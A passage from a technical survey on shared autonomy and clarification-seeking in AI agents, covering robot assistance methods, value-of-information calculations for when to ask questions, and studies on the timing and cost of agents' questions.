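Suppose the arm has reached the point between the two bottles, the robot considers them equally likely to be the goal, and the person has let go of the joystick. The penalty is 2 for grasping the correct bottle and 10 for grasping the wrong one, so a guess has an average penalty of 6. Asking adds a penalty of 1 but lets the robot grasp the correct bottle, for a total of 3. Waiting adds 0.5 per step and gives the robot no new information. But hindsight optimization calculates the total for waiting as 0.5 + 2 = 2.5, because it assumes that the robot will know the goal by the next step. The robot therefore waits, repeats the calculation, and keeps waiting.

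This matters less when the person is steering continuously, since the robot then learns from every command. Javdani and colleagues chose the method partly for this reason, and partly because people find it frustrating when a system treats them as a source of answers. The assumption of continuous input fits delegated computer work much less well, because the person may send nothing for an hour after giving instructions.

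The method also assumes that people keep one goal and choose their commands as if the robot weren't helping. Participants in the grasping task who let the robot do most of the work broke the second assumption. Newer studies also test the first. For example, participants in *Shared Autonomy Assisted by Impedance-Driven Anisotropic Guidance Field* (2026) switch from one piece of stationery to another partway through a reach.

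### Sharing control according to uncertainty

A more recent approach keeps blending but sets the weights from the whole belief. Genua, Tabasso and colleagues (2026), in *Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks*, use entropy, which measures how spread out a belief is. With n goals, they divide it by its maximum to get a number between 0 and 1:

Ĥ = −Σ b(g) log b(g) / log n

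Ĥ is 1 when every goal is equally likely and 0 when one is certain. With two goals, a belief of 0.75 in one of them gives an Ĥ of about 0.81, and 0.98 gives about 0.14.

The controller then plans a short way ahead, choosing positions p that keep this cost low (leaving out a term for the hand's orientation):

Cost = Ĥ × w‖p − p_h‖² + (1 − Ĥ) × w Σ b(g)‖p − g‖²

Here p_h is the position the person is commanding, g is the position of each possible goal, and w is a constant. Without limits on the movement, the cost is lowest at p = Ĥ p_h + (1 − Ĥ) Σ b(g) g, which is another weighted average. This could pull the arm toward an empty spot between two objects, or toward an obstacle. The danger is reduced because the pull is weak when the belief is spread out, and because the controller has to keep a minimum distance from obstacles.

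Genua and colleagues tested the method with 20 people, who used a game controller to take three items in order from a container. The system inferred the target from their commands and from where they looked on the screen. It had to consider six possible goals, and on average became 90% confident in one after 2.6 seconds. The two comparison methods set the level of assistance by distance:

| Method | Average time per item | Average path length | Average control input |
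|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy-based | 4.40 s | 0.47 m | 19.7 |
| Takes over near a target given in advance | 11.22 s | 0.84 m | 49.8 |
| Weighs all targets by distance | 24.70 s | 2.37 m | 108.1 |

These differences are large, and the entropy-based method beat one that already knew the target. Part of the gain may come from the eye tracker, which neither comparison method used. Genua and colleagues plan to test the method without it. Participants' ratings of the two faster methods didn't differ significantly, and perceived control was about the same (5.65 and 5.80 out of 7), so this study gives no sign that people resented the extra assistance.

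Entropy measures how uncertain the goal is, but not whether that uncertainty affects which action would help. When all goals are equally likely, Ĥ is 1 and the robot gives no help toward any of them, even if moving forward would suit them all. In the feeding task, such a controller would have left people to turn the fork themselves until it had some idea which bite they wanted. Inferring the goal quickly from eye movements shortens this delay but doesn't eliminate it.

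*End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms* (2026) trains inference and assistance together and gives the assistance policy the full belief, so the system learns how much to help. Its analysis supports reducing help and giving the person more control as the goal becomes less certain, but increasing help when the surroundings restrict movement. When the goal was very uncertain, the method's completion times were 23% better than those of systems that handled inference and assistance separately. However, always reducing help under uncertainty would rule out the early help that worked well in the feeding study.

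### Helping without a list of goals

Most of these methods need a list of possible goals and a partner model. *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) removes both requirements, along with the need to know the machine's physics. Its software copilot learns by trial and error, using a neural network that estimates the value of each possible action from the situation and the person's command. Part of the reward is general, such as a penalty for tilting the craft, and the rest comes from feedback on whether the attempt succeeded.

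The copilot doesn't simply take the most valuable action, because people find it hard to control a machine that ignores them. Instead it rules out actions that are much worse than the best one, and takes whichever remaining action is closest to the person's command. An action a stays in if:

Q(a) − Q(worst) ≥ (1 − α) × [Q(best) − Q(worst)]

The tolerance α runs from 0, where the copilot always takes the best action, to 1, where the person's command always goes through. Suppose α is 0.6 and the best action is worth 10 points more than the worst. The copilot then keeps any command worth at least 4 points more than the worst. If the person's command is worth only 3 points more, the copilot replaces it with the most similar action that meets the threshold.

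Reddy and colleagues tested the copilot with 12 people playing Lunar Lander. The copilot couldn't see the landing site, so it relied on the player's commands for that information. Every player's success rate was significantly higher with the copilot than alone. In a smaller trial, four people had to land a real quadrotor with its camera facing a chosen object. The person could concentrate on the camera while the copilot found the landing pad, and the two did better together than either did alone.

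The copilot needs a lot of practice, though, so Reddy and colleagues first trained it without a person and then refined it with each participant. A copilot trained with one kind of pilot may also be less helpful to others. One simulated pilot steered sideways toward the landing site but never used the main engine. It succeeded 46% of the time with a copilot trained alongside it, but at most 10% of the time with copilots trained alongside other pilots or alone. When the list of goals and a good model of the pilot were available, Bayesian goal inference worked better than learning directly from the commands.

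*Residual policy learning* removes the goal from the problem altogether. Schaff and Walter (2020), in *Residual Policy Learning for Shared Autonomy*, add a learned correction a_r to the person's command a_h:

Executed action = a_h + a_r

Training minimizes the average size of a_r while keeping the total reward above a set level. The reward covers only what matters for every goal, such as not crashing. The person makes all the decisions about where to go.

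In a study with 16 people, this copilot raised success in Lunar Lander to about 90%. It also helped the same people fly to a floating target, a task it had never trained on. Of another 16 people who flew a simulated drone with the copilot, seven had significantly more successes and 11 had significantly fewer crashes. But the copilot often overrode commands to steady the drone, so more attempts ran out of time.

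A copilot that only has to prevent crashes may prevent success too. In the drone simulation, Schaff and Walter trained one copilot with a simulated pilot that was slow to change its actions. The copilot cut that pilot's crashes from 23.4% of flights to 0.8%, but successes also fell, from 67.6% to 6.0%. Copilots trained with more varied pilots did much better. For tests with people, they used a copilot trained with imitations of several real beginners for 100 million time steps, far more than any person could complete.

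The designer can also limit how often the agent steps in. Tan, Koleczek and colleagues (2021), in *On Optimizing Interventions in Shared Autonomy*, count an intervention whenever the agent's action differs from the person's. They compare a fixed budget of interventions per attempt with a penalty λ for each one. A third version adjusts the penalty after every step to approach a target rate c:

λ ← λ + η(I − c)

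I is 1 if the agent has just intervened and 0 if it hasn't. η sets how fast the penalty λ changes. With a target of 10%, each intervention raises λ by 0.9η and each step without one lowers it by 0.1η, so λ stays level on average when the agent intervenes on one step in ten.

Only the budget guarantees a limit on interventions, but an agent that has used it up can't prevent a later crash. The budget did very badly with a slow simulated pilot, whose flights lasted longer and so needed more corrections. The fixed penalty usually gave the best results for a given number of interventions. In a Super Mario game, it achieved a nearly optimal score while intervening on 21% of steps, although someone has to find a suitable penalty for each task. The self-adjusting version avoids that work, but it often exceeded its target when intervening increased the reward enough. Tan and colleagues used only simulated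 pilots, so it isn't clear that people care mainly about the number of interventions. All three versions count a slight correction the same as a complete reversal.

Since then, some researchers have started from robot models that have already learned many tasks. *Assistron* (2026) combines an off-the-shelf vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and instructions into movements, with Bayesian inference about the person's goal. In one test, people used speech and a joystick to rearrange objects to match a picture that the robot couldn't see. They had to give input 56.5% of the time, and the robot worked alone for the rest.

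*Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) represents the belief as a particle filter, a set of guesses like the one POMCP uses. In its user study, 11 of 12 people preferred its method to the alternatives, and the other preferred steering without help. Their complaints about two earlier systems resembled those in the grasping study: one system "often resisted their inputs," and the other "kept interrupting by predicting the wrong goal."

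## Deciding whether a question is worth its cost

A robot that uses hindsight optimization can keep waiting between two bottles because it expects to learn its partner's goal without asking. To decide well whether to ask or act, an agent has to estimate how much an answer would improve its next action and weigh that against the partner's effort in answering.

### The value of an answer

Let b(θ) be the agent's belief about a hidden state θ, such as which of two branches a user wants to delete, and let U(θ, a) be the utility of action a if θ is true. If the agent acts now, the most it can expect is:

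V(b) = max over a of Σ b(θ) U(θ, a), summing over θ

After asking question q, the agent will receive some answer y and update its belief to b_y. It doesn't know the answer in advance, so it averages over the possible ones:

Net value of q = Σ P(y | q) V(b_y) − V(b) − c, summing over y

The first term is the expected value of the best action after an answer, the second is the value of the best action now, and c is the cost of asking. The value of information is the first term minus the second.

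Suppose a coding agent is 80% sure which branch the user wants to delete. Using invented utilities, if deleting the right branch is worth 1 and deleting the wrong one is worth 0, acting now has an expected value of 0.8. A perfect answer from the user would raise this to 1, so the answer is worth 0.2. If deletion is permanent and deleting the wrong branch is worth −4, acting now has an expected value of 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 4 = 0, so the same answer is worth 1. If having to answer lowers the user's utility by 0.3, the agent should ask in the second case but not in the first.

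People sometimes misread a question or answer carelessly. If the user's answer is wrong 10% of the time, the permanent deletion works out as follows:

| User's answer | Probability | Belief in the branch they name | Value of deleting it | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The branch the agent expected | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.86 | Delete it |
| The other branch | 0.26 | 0.69 | −0.54 | Delete nothing, for a value of 0 |

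The expected value after asking is 0.74 × 0.86, or about 0.64, compared with 1 for a perfect answer. The question is still worth its cost of 0.3, but if the user names the unexpected branch, the agent shouldn't simply obey. It should leave both branches alone or check again. (An answer about the world, as opposed to what the user wants, can also be wrong because the user is mistaken.)

A free answer can't lower the expected value of acting, because the agent could always ignore it. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) proves this for an agent that updates its belief by Bayes' rule and has the same actions available before and after the answer. For such an agent, only the cost of asking can make a question a bad idea.

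### Why one confidence threshold fails

A simpler rule is to ask whenever the agent's confidence is below a fixed threshold. The agent is 80% sure in both of the cases above, so this rule has to treat them alike. If success is worth 1 and an error costs L, a perfect answer is worth (1 − p)(1 + L) to an agent that would otherwise act with confidence p. The agent should therefore ask when:

p < 1 − c / (1 + L)

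The right threshold varies with both the stakes and the cost of the question:

| Cost of asking | Threshold if an error costs 0 | Threshold if an error costs 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 98% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 94% |

If a designer sets the threshold at 90% for tasks where questions take little effort to answer and errors are harmless, the agent will also delete things permanently when it is only 91% sure. Horvitz's thresholds for LookOut also depended on the stakes, but someone had to specify the utility of asking. Here, that utility follows from how the answers would change the agent's action.

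A single confidence figure can also combine two kinds of doubt. A coding agent may have a clear request but low confidence that its fix will work, so asking the user about the request won't help. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) therefore has the model estimate its confidence in the action and its uncertainty about the request separately.

### An algorithm for language-model agents

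*Learning to Ask Good Questions* (2018) trained a neural network to rank clarification questions about a written post by how likely and how useful their possible answers were. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, do a similar calculation by prompting a general language model, with no extra training:

1. The model gives a probability to each candidate for the hidden state, such as each disease a patient might have.
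2. It writes a few questions with a fixed set of answers, such as yes or no.
3. For each question, it predicts what the user would reply under each candidate. Weighting these predictions by the belief gives the probability of each reply.
4. It imagines receiving each reply and estimates the candidates' probabilities again.
5. The agent calculates the net value of every question. If the highest is above zero, it asks that question and repeats the process with the real reply. Otherwise it commits to the action with the highest expected utility.

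Dong and colleagues tested this in four domains. In the first, the agent had to guess which of 100 animals the user was thinking of, with a reward of 1. In the second, it had to diagnose one of 15 diseases, using records of real conversations between doctors and patients, with a reward of 10. In the third, it saw a traveler's five previous flight choices and had to predict the next one from three options. The fourth was a simulated online shop in which the researchers removed details from the shopping requests.

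The experiments compared the method with asking nothing, asking a fixed number of questions, telling the model to ask when unsure, and asking until the model's stated confidence reached a threshold. The scores below are for GPT-4.1, after subtracting the cost of the questions. The first two domains share one score, which is the total from ten animal games and one diagnosis, with a maximum of 20.

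| Method | Animals and diagnosis, cost 0.01 | Same, cost 0.05 | Flights, cost 0.01 | Same, cost 0.05 | Shopping, cost 0.01 | Same, cost 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No questions | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.54 | **0.54** |
| Ask when unsure | 10.26 | 2.89 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| Best fixed number | **14.40** | 8.30 | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| Best confidence threshold | 11.49 | 7.84 | 0.22 | 0.17 | **0.60** | 0.53 |
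| Value of information | 14.14 | **9.07** | **0.35** | **0.25** | **0.60** | 0.52 |

Choosing questions by value of information did slightly worse than asking a fixed 20 questions when the cost per question was very low, and slightly worse than asking none in the shop when the cost was higher. But the table favors the fixed-number and threshold methods, because it shows their best setting for each column, chosen after the results were in. A designer with a new task wouldn't know which setting to use.

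Dong and colleagues tested a wider range of question costs with Gemini 2.5 Flash in the guessing and diagnosis tasks. The value-of-information method scored higher than the best alternative at costs of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.05, with its largest lead at 0.05 (5.01 to 3.65). It scored lower at 0.10 (1.38 to 2.28) and at 0.20, where it scored −0.96 and asking nothing would have scored about 0. A second table for the same model and tasks gives the scores at a cost of 0.05 as 4.05 and 3.79, so the lead there may be only 0.26 points rather than 1.36.

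Two examples show how the value-of-information method adapts to the stakes, with the same penalty of 0.05 per question in both. In an animal guessing game, the value-of-information agent stopped after eight questions and guessed correctly, while an agent with a 90% confidence threshold asked 17 questions and made the same guess. In a diagnosis task, the threshold agent stopped after nine questions, 90% sure of the wrong disease, while the value-of-information agent asked 13 and changed its diagnosis.

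### Where the calculation goes wrong

The model supplies its own probabilities, so if it is overconfident, it undervalues questions. Suppose the agent deleting branches assigns a 95% probability to being right when it is right only 80% of the time. It would estimate the value of acting at 0.95 − 4 × 0.05 = 0.75 and the value of an answer at 0.25. If asking subtracts 0.3, it would act without asking, even though the answer is really worth 1. Dong and colleagues found that the models' stated probabilities were reasonably accurate for animals but less so for diseases.

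The fourth step of the algorithm can introduce a different error. Under Bayes' rule, the possible new beliefs, weighted by the probability of each reply, average out to the current belief. A language model that estimates the probabilities afresh may not follow this rule. If imagining any reply makes it more confident, even an irrelevant question will look valuable. This might be why the method asked too many questions when they were expensive. In the flight task, an agent apparently made the opposite error and undervalued its questions. When questions cost 0.05, the agent given the true cost scored 0.25, while one told they cost 0.01 scored 0.28.

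The algorithm also looks only one question ahead. Suppose the user could mean any of four branches with equal probability, deleting the right one is worth 1, deleting the wrong one costs 1, and doing nothing is worth 0. A yes-or-no question that rules out two branches leaves even odds, so acting is still worth 0 and the question appears worthless. But a second such question would identify the branch. If each costs 0.1, asking both gains 0.8, and an agent that looks one question ahead never asks the first. Looking further ahead means simulating every sequence of questions and replies, which soon becomes too expensive. (The value of the same question can also change as the task goes on, which this calculation has to work out again at every step.)

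Finally, the utilities have to be on the same scale as the user's effort. A cost of 0.05 per question means that 20 questions are as bad as failing to guess an animal, and 200 are as bad as a wrong diagnosis. Dong and colleagues chose these figures and gave every question the same cost, however long or tedious. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues instead let users set how many words they are willing to read and write per message. A message within this budget has no cost, and beyond it the cost rises steadily, reaching 1 at twice the budget. A word budget is easier for a user to set, but the designer has still decided that a message of twice that length cancels out a perfect result.

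### When the user can correct a mistake

Acting can also give the agent information. If the user notices a mistake and corrects it, the agent learns what it could have asked. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues account for this in their method, REVOIR, by adding the expected value of a correction to the value of acting.

In the first branch example, the agent is 80% sure and an error carries no penalty. Suppose asking a question lowers the payoff by 0.1, and correcting a mistake lowers it by 0.3, after which the agent succeeds. Acting first is worth 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.94, and asking first is worth 0.9. The agent should therefore act first, although asking would be better if corrections were impossible. This reasoning applies only if the user can spot the mistake and the agent can undo it.

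Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR on ambiguous factual questions, with a language model playing the user. In a comparison that used the small model Llama-3.1-8B and allowed corrections, only REVOIR reduced the total number of questions and corrections. Ordinary reasoning was a poor substitute for the calculation. When set to reason above low effort, GPT-5.4-mini asked very few questions, and its answers improved little.

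They also tested REVOIR on simulated cooking tasks in which the user had unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk. REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of the preferences when given examples of other users' preferences, and about half without them. A model fine-tuned to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR did with the examples. REVOIR looks only one step ahead too, and it hasn't been tested with real users.

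### Uncertainty about a tool call

Agents often act by calling a tool, such as a program that sends an email, which has a fixed list of parameters to fill in. *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents* (Suri, Mathur and colleagues, 2025) uses this list to calculate the agent's belief, so the model doesn't have to state a probability. A parameter the user has specified gets a probability of 1, one with n remaining possibilities gets 1/n, and the agent multiplies these probabilities together.

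Suppose a user asks an agent to email a confidential report to Alex. The contacts include two people called Alex, and the report could be sent in three file formats. If all six possible calls are equally likely, each has a probability of 1/6. Asking which Alex would raise the probability of the right call to 1/3, while asking about the format would raise it to 1/2. The method therefore has the agent ask about the format first, even though sending the report to the wrong person would be far worse than sending it in the wrong format. Its value of information measures only the chance of making exactly the right call, so it doesn't account for how bad each mistake would be.

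The cost term is also unusual. It is zero for the first question about any parameter and rises with each repeat, which prevents redundant questions but doesn't represent the user's effort. The agent still needs thresholds, including a confidence level above which it acts and a minimum value below which it stops asking.

Suri and colleagues tested the method on simulated requests involving documents, vehicles, shares, travel and files. On ambiguous requests with GPT-4o, 59.7% of its tool calls were entirely correct, and it asked 1.39 questions per task. An agent that had the same information about the tools in its prompt got 55.7% entirely correct and asked 2.56 questions per task. The new method still asked about one question per task when the original request was complete, which suggests that treating every open parameter as uncertain leads to some unnecessary questions.

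### Training agents to ask

Instead of calculating the value of each question, developers can train a model to ask useful ones. In reinforcement learning, the model has many conversations and becomes more likely to repeat what earned a high reward, so the choice of reward is crucial.

In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model for the result of the whole conversation. They removed between one and 15 details from a long description of a photograph, then had an 8-billion-parameter model question a simulated user who knew the full description. The reward was the share of missing details the model recovered. The questions' contributions add up to this share, so maximizing the share roughly maximizes the questions' combined value.

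With one question allowed per missing detail, training raised recovery from 27.7% to 78.2%. Training made no significant difference when no questions were allowed, so the gain came from asking better questions rather than guessing better. When the model could decide when to stop asking, it usually asked too few questions and recovered less, probably because it had trained with a set number of questions and never had to make that decision.

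They then ran a preregistered study with 76 people, who described a picture for an AI system to recreate and could stop answering questions at any time. The trained model produced images closer to the original than the untrained one. With the trained model, people answered an average of 2.81 questions instead of 4.90 and finished each round in about 440 seconds instead of 534, but they had more to read and write because both questions and answers were longer. This is better evidence than any of the simulated tests, although the images improved only slightly and participants always had the target picture in front of them. People who are still working out what they want may find the questions harder to answer.

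Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, use separate rewards to teach a model how to ask and when to ask. The reward for how to ask measures how much the user's reply raises the probability that a fixed copy of the model gives to the correct answer. The reward for when to ask adds 0.3 for asking about an ambiguous request, and subtracts 0.3 for failing to do so or for asking about a clear one. On financial questions, the trained 7-billion-parameter model asked for clarification on 87% of ambiguous requests and 26% of clear ones. The same base model, when only prompted to choose between asking and answering, asked on 33% of ambiguous requests and 41% of clear ones, so it was more likely to ask when it didn't need to. The method requires training data that labels each request as ambiguous or clear.

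Suri and colleagues multiply the reward by the agent's certainty when it calls a tool, and by its uncertainty when it asks a question. On a test of whether to call a tool, ask, decline or answer directly, this raised a 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 36.5% to 65.2%, compared with 55.0% for ordinary rewards. These figures are the best of three training runs. The new reward did slightly worse than the ordinary one when scoring was based on the probabilities the model gave to the possible responses.

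A trained model responds quickly because it doesn't simulate replies before each question, but the balance it learned between asking and acting may not suit a new user. *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (2025) addresses this by including the penalty for asking a question in the model's input during training. A user in a hurry can then raise that penalty without retraining the model.

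### Choosing the question

A question has value only if at least one answer would change what the agent does. Suppose the agent is 95% sure which branch to delete, errors carry no penalty, and answers are wrong 10% of the time. If the user names the other branch, the agent's confidence in its first choice falls to about 68%, but it should still delete that branch. Since neither answer would change its choice, the question has no value, even though the answer could greatly change the agent's belief.

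This is the main objection to choosing questions by information gain, the expected fall in uncertainty. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) uses information gain as a training reward, which works well when every missing fact affects the action. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues used GPT-5.4-mini to test two variants of REVOIR, one that maximized information gain and one that asked until its uncertainty was low enough. Both gave answers about as good as the original's but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions. Pranav M R and colleagues give the example of someone who wants a picture of a family having breakfast. If the picture is for a furniture catalog, it makes sense to ask about the table before the food.

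The partner also has to be able to answer. If a question would be worth 1 with an answer but the user can answer it only 30% of the time, its expected value is 0.3, and the user still has to read it every time. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026), in *Asking What Matters*, studied this by removing some of the information from software bug reports. Questions that a typical reporter could answer tended to ask for something visible and specific, such as an error message or the Python version. Unanswerable questions often asked about the program's internal workings, such as the order in which its components run.

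Error messages and similar details of the failure also had the strongest association with whether a coding agent fixed the bug, though the ranking is uncertain because the estimates overlap. Vijayvargiya and colleagues trained a small model called CLARITI to ask answerable questions about the most useful kinds of information, without repeating itself or asking for what the report already contained. A separate coding agent then used the replies, which a simulated user took from the complete bug report:

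| Source of the questions | Bugs fixed | Average number of questions |
|---|---|---|
| No questions | 22.4% | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| CLARITI without the reward for answerable questions | 24.4% | 2.5 |
| Complete bug report, no questions needed | 41.6% | 0 |

Removing the reward for answerable questions eliminated almost all of the benefit. But the share of answerable questions fell only from 37% to 34%, so the loss probably has other causes too. At 37%, even the best version usually asked for something the user couldn't provide or had already said. On one bug, GPT-5 produced only questions the user couldn't answer, and CLARITI asked nothing.

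## Timing questions and sharing one person's attention

An agent that asks all its questions before starting work will ask about things it could have found out for itself a few minutes later. If it waits, it may have to guess, and then redo any work that depends on a wrong guess. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that spends 30 actions building a quarterly report before realizing that the user meant fiscal quarters, not calendar quarters. One question at the second step could have prevented this.

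### How earlier work reduces the value of an answer

Gulati and colleagues describe the loss with a quantity they call commitment. C(t) is the share of the agent's actions up to time t that depend on the missing information, and it limits what an answer can still be worth:

Value of an answer at time t ≤ value at the start × (1 − C(t))

Suppose knowing the right file format from the start would raise an agent's chance of success by 0.4. If half of its actions so far depended on the format, an answer now can raise that chance by at most 0.2.

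The formula assumes that the agent can't undo those actions, which is true of a sent email but not of most edits to a file. It also undervalues answers that come early. If the agent has taken only one action and that action depended on the format, C is 1 and the formula gives the answer no value, even though the agent would have only one action to redo. The formula is more useful as a rough guide to which questions are urgent.

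A missing goal affects nearly everything the agent does, so an answer about it should lose value quickly. A missing input, such as which database table holds the customer records, affects only the steps that use the data, and the agent can often find the table on its own. Constraints are harder to predict. An agent may not notice a missing constraint until it has broken it, and correcting finished work can introduce new errors. In one test task, agents learned halfway through that a budget report should give its figures in thousands, and some made rounding mistakes when they converted the figures they had already written.

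### Supplying the answer at fixed points

To measure the effect of timing alone, Gulati and colleagues did not let the agents decide whether to ask. They used 84 task variants, each missing a goal, an input, a constraint, some background context, or more than one of these. The variants came from the benchmarks MCP-Atlas (short tasks with software tools), TheAgentCompany (office work at a simulated company) and SWE-Bench Pro (code repair).

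The missing information arrived in a message from the user after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the actions that the same model needed when it had full instructions. In two further conditions, the agent had full instructions from the start or never received the information. Three models attempted every variant three times in each condition, and a fourth did so on MCP-Atlas only, for a total of 6,048 runs. The scores below are the share of cases in which at least one of the three attempts succeeded:

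| Benchmark and missing information | Never | At 10% | At 30% | At 50% | At 70% | At 90% | Full instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas, goal | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.80 |
| MCP-Atlas, input | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| MCP-Atlas, constraint | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, goal | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
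| SWE-Bench Pro, input | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, constraint | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.81 |

On MCP-Atlas, an early answer about the goal almost made up for the incomplete instructions, while an answer 70% of the way through the task made no difference. One task asked for data in a format suitable for a spreadsheet. Agents that learned at 10% that this meant CSV used it from the start. At 50%, two of three models had to discard three to five actions, and at 90% all three had finished in the wrong format. Early answers about inputs helped less than early answers about the goal, but their usefulness declined more slowly.

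The paper's SWE-Bench Pro results contradict its abstract, which says that any clarification after the midpoint leaves the agent worse off than no clarification. Even 90% of the way through, an answer about a goal, input or constraint left agents well above the score they got without one. On MCP-Atlas, scores fell well below the no-clarification score only for inputs at 90% and for background context at 70% (0.40, compared with 0.60), and the context result comes from only five combinations of task and model.

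The evidence that timing matters is weakest for constraints. On MCP-Atlas, agents scored 0.12 both with full instructions and without the constraint, so the benchmark can't show whether timing matters. On TheAgentCompany, no agent completed any of the constraint tasks. Only SWE-Bench Pro provides usable evidence, and there later answers still helped, but less than earlier ones.

The SWE-Bench Pro scores may understate the effect of timing, because some tasks needed only one action, so all five answers arrived at the same point. The samples are also small, with 18 to 31 combinations of task and model in each row. Some scores are higher than those with full instructions, which is probably noise. TheAgentCompany adds little evidence, since agents completed at most 29% of its tasks even with full instructions. The evidence supports asking about goals first, but not setting a fixed deadline for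 every kind of question.

Late answers also wasted work. As the answer moved from the 10% point to the 90% point, the share of pre-answer actions that a fully informed agent would not have taken rose from 0% to 21.7% on TheAgentCompany and from 38.4% to 52.9% on MCP-Atlas. These figures are upper limits because they include useful exploration, such as looking through a database for the right table.

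### When models ask on their own

Gulati and colleagues also ran 300 sessions on TheAgentCompany in which the agents could ask questions at any time. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, on average halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. The questions were partly prompted, because the instructions warned that information might be missing and told the agents to ask for it.

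The paper concludes that none of the models asks at the best time. That concern is reasonable for questions about goals, but the estimate of the best time comes mostly from MCP-Atlas. On TheAgentCompany, the timing of an answer about the goal made no reliable difference. Asking more often didn't bring more success either, with Claude completing 11% of its sessions and GPT-5.2 completing 3%.

Newer models have since replaced all three. Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *PersonaCUABench*, gave nine models 74 web tasks in the words of simulated users, who often left out requirements. The table shows how often three of the newer models asked at least one question:

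| Model | Finding information | Taking an action, such as booking |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 23.0% | 53.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11.8% | 49.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.0% | 6.4% |

Only 24% of the 609 questions the nine models asked were about a requirement the user had left out, while 53% were about something the user had already said. When Li and colleagues required GPT-6 Astra to ask before its first action, its average completion score didn't improve (0.421, compared with 0.434). Asking early apparently doesn't help unless the question is about a missing requirement. The simulated user's answers may also have contributed to the result, since 78% of them in the main experiment contained invented details.

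In *DelegationBench*, Pochampally (2026) found that all ten models tested asked the user less often when doing a task with tools than when judging whether someone else's proposed action needed approval. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. The two settings differed in several ways, so the cause isn't clear. Both studies measured whether models ask, but not how far into a task they ask.

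Some evidence also suggests that agents ask too little about goals, where timing seems to matter most. In the software maintenance tests described earlier, Ji and colleagues found that agents asked more as the target of an instruction became vaguer. But when the intended action became vaguer, Claude Haiku's rate of asking in one coding tool rose from 30.2% to 63.1%, then fell to 49.6% at the vaguest level. If it's unclear which branch to delete, an agent can list the candidates and ask the user to pick one. A good question is harder to write when it's unclear what the user wants done at all.

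### Putting a limit on interruptions

A simple way to protect the user's time is to limit how many questions the agent can ask. In *Ask Less, Ask Better*, Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026) tested limits of one to three questions with eight models in customer-service and shopping tasks. Without a limit, the agents asked an average of 2.84 questions per session. The researchers counted each question as one unit of attention, then added up to one unit if it was hard to read and up to another if the answer would be of little use or the agent could have found it elsewhere.

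The limits reduced this burden by 36–73% and kept 86–94% of the task reward. They removed a larger share of the benefit of asking than of the total reward, because the total includes what the agents would have earned without asking anything. Having the agent check each question against a record of the user's earlier answers reduced the burden by another 13% with little further loss of reward.

Limiting each agent's questions is less useful when one person supervises several agents. Five agents with two questions each can still interrupt ten times, perhaps all in the same minute. Batching the questions reduces interruptions, but *Calm Agent* (2026) points out that this can delay an urgent decision. The agents need some way to decide which questions to ask the person and which to try to answer themselves.

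### Searching, asking or carrying on

In *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) model a person with several agents, each working on its own task. Each agent lacks one piece of information, such as the longest delivery time a buyer will accept. This information may be in old records, or only the person may know it.

In each period, an agent can either search the records or do a unit of work that doesn't need the answer. It can also send the person a question and keep searching or working while it waits. If a search succeeds first, the agent withdraws the question. The person is available only some of the time and answers at most one question per period. The aim is to minimize the total penalty for delays, searches, interruptions and answers.

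Each failed search makes the next one less promising, because it suggests that the answer isn't in the records. Let p be the probability that the records contain the answer, and α the chance that one search finds it if they do. After k failed searches, the chance that the next one succeeds is:

q(k) = pα(1 − α)^k / (1 − p + p(1 − α)^k)

With p = 0.6 and α = 0.5, the first search succeeds with probability 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. After one failure, the chance is 0.15 / (0.4 + 0.3), or about 0.21. It then keeps falling:

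| Failed searches so far | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the next search succeeds | 30% | 21% | 14% | 8% | 4% | 2% |

Consider an agent that has sent its question and has no other work to do. While the person is away, another search is worthwhile if:

q(k) × (η + w/a) > c

Here η is the cost of the person's answer, w the cost of each period of delay, a the probability that the person is available in any period, and c the cost of a search. With η = w = 1 and a = 0.5, a successful search saves 1 + 1/0.5 = 3. If c = 0.1, the agent should keep searching while a search has more than a 3.3% chance of success, so it should stop after five failures.

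The best time for the agent to ask its question depends on the penalty for interrupting. With the same figures, it should ask immediately if the penalty is 1.5 or less, but only after three failed searches if the penalty is 8.

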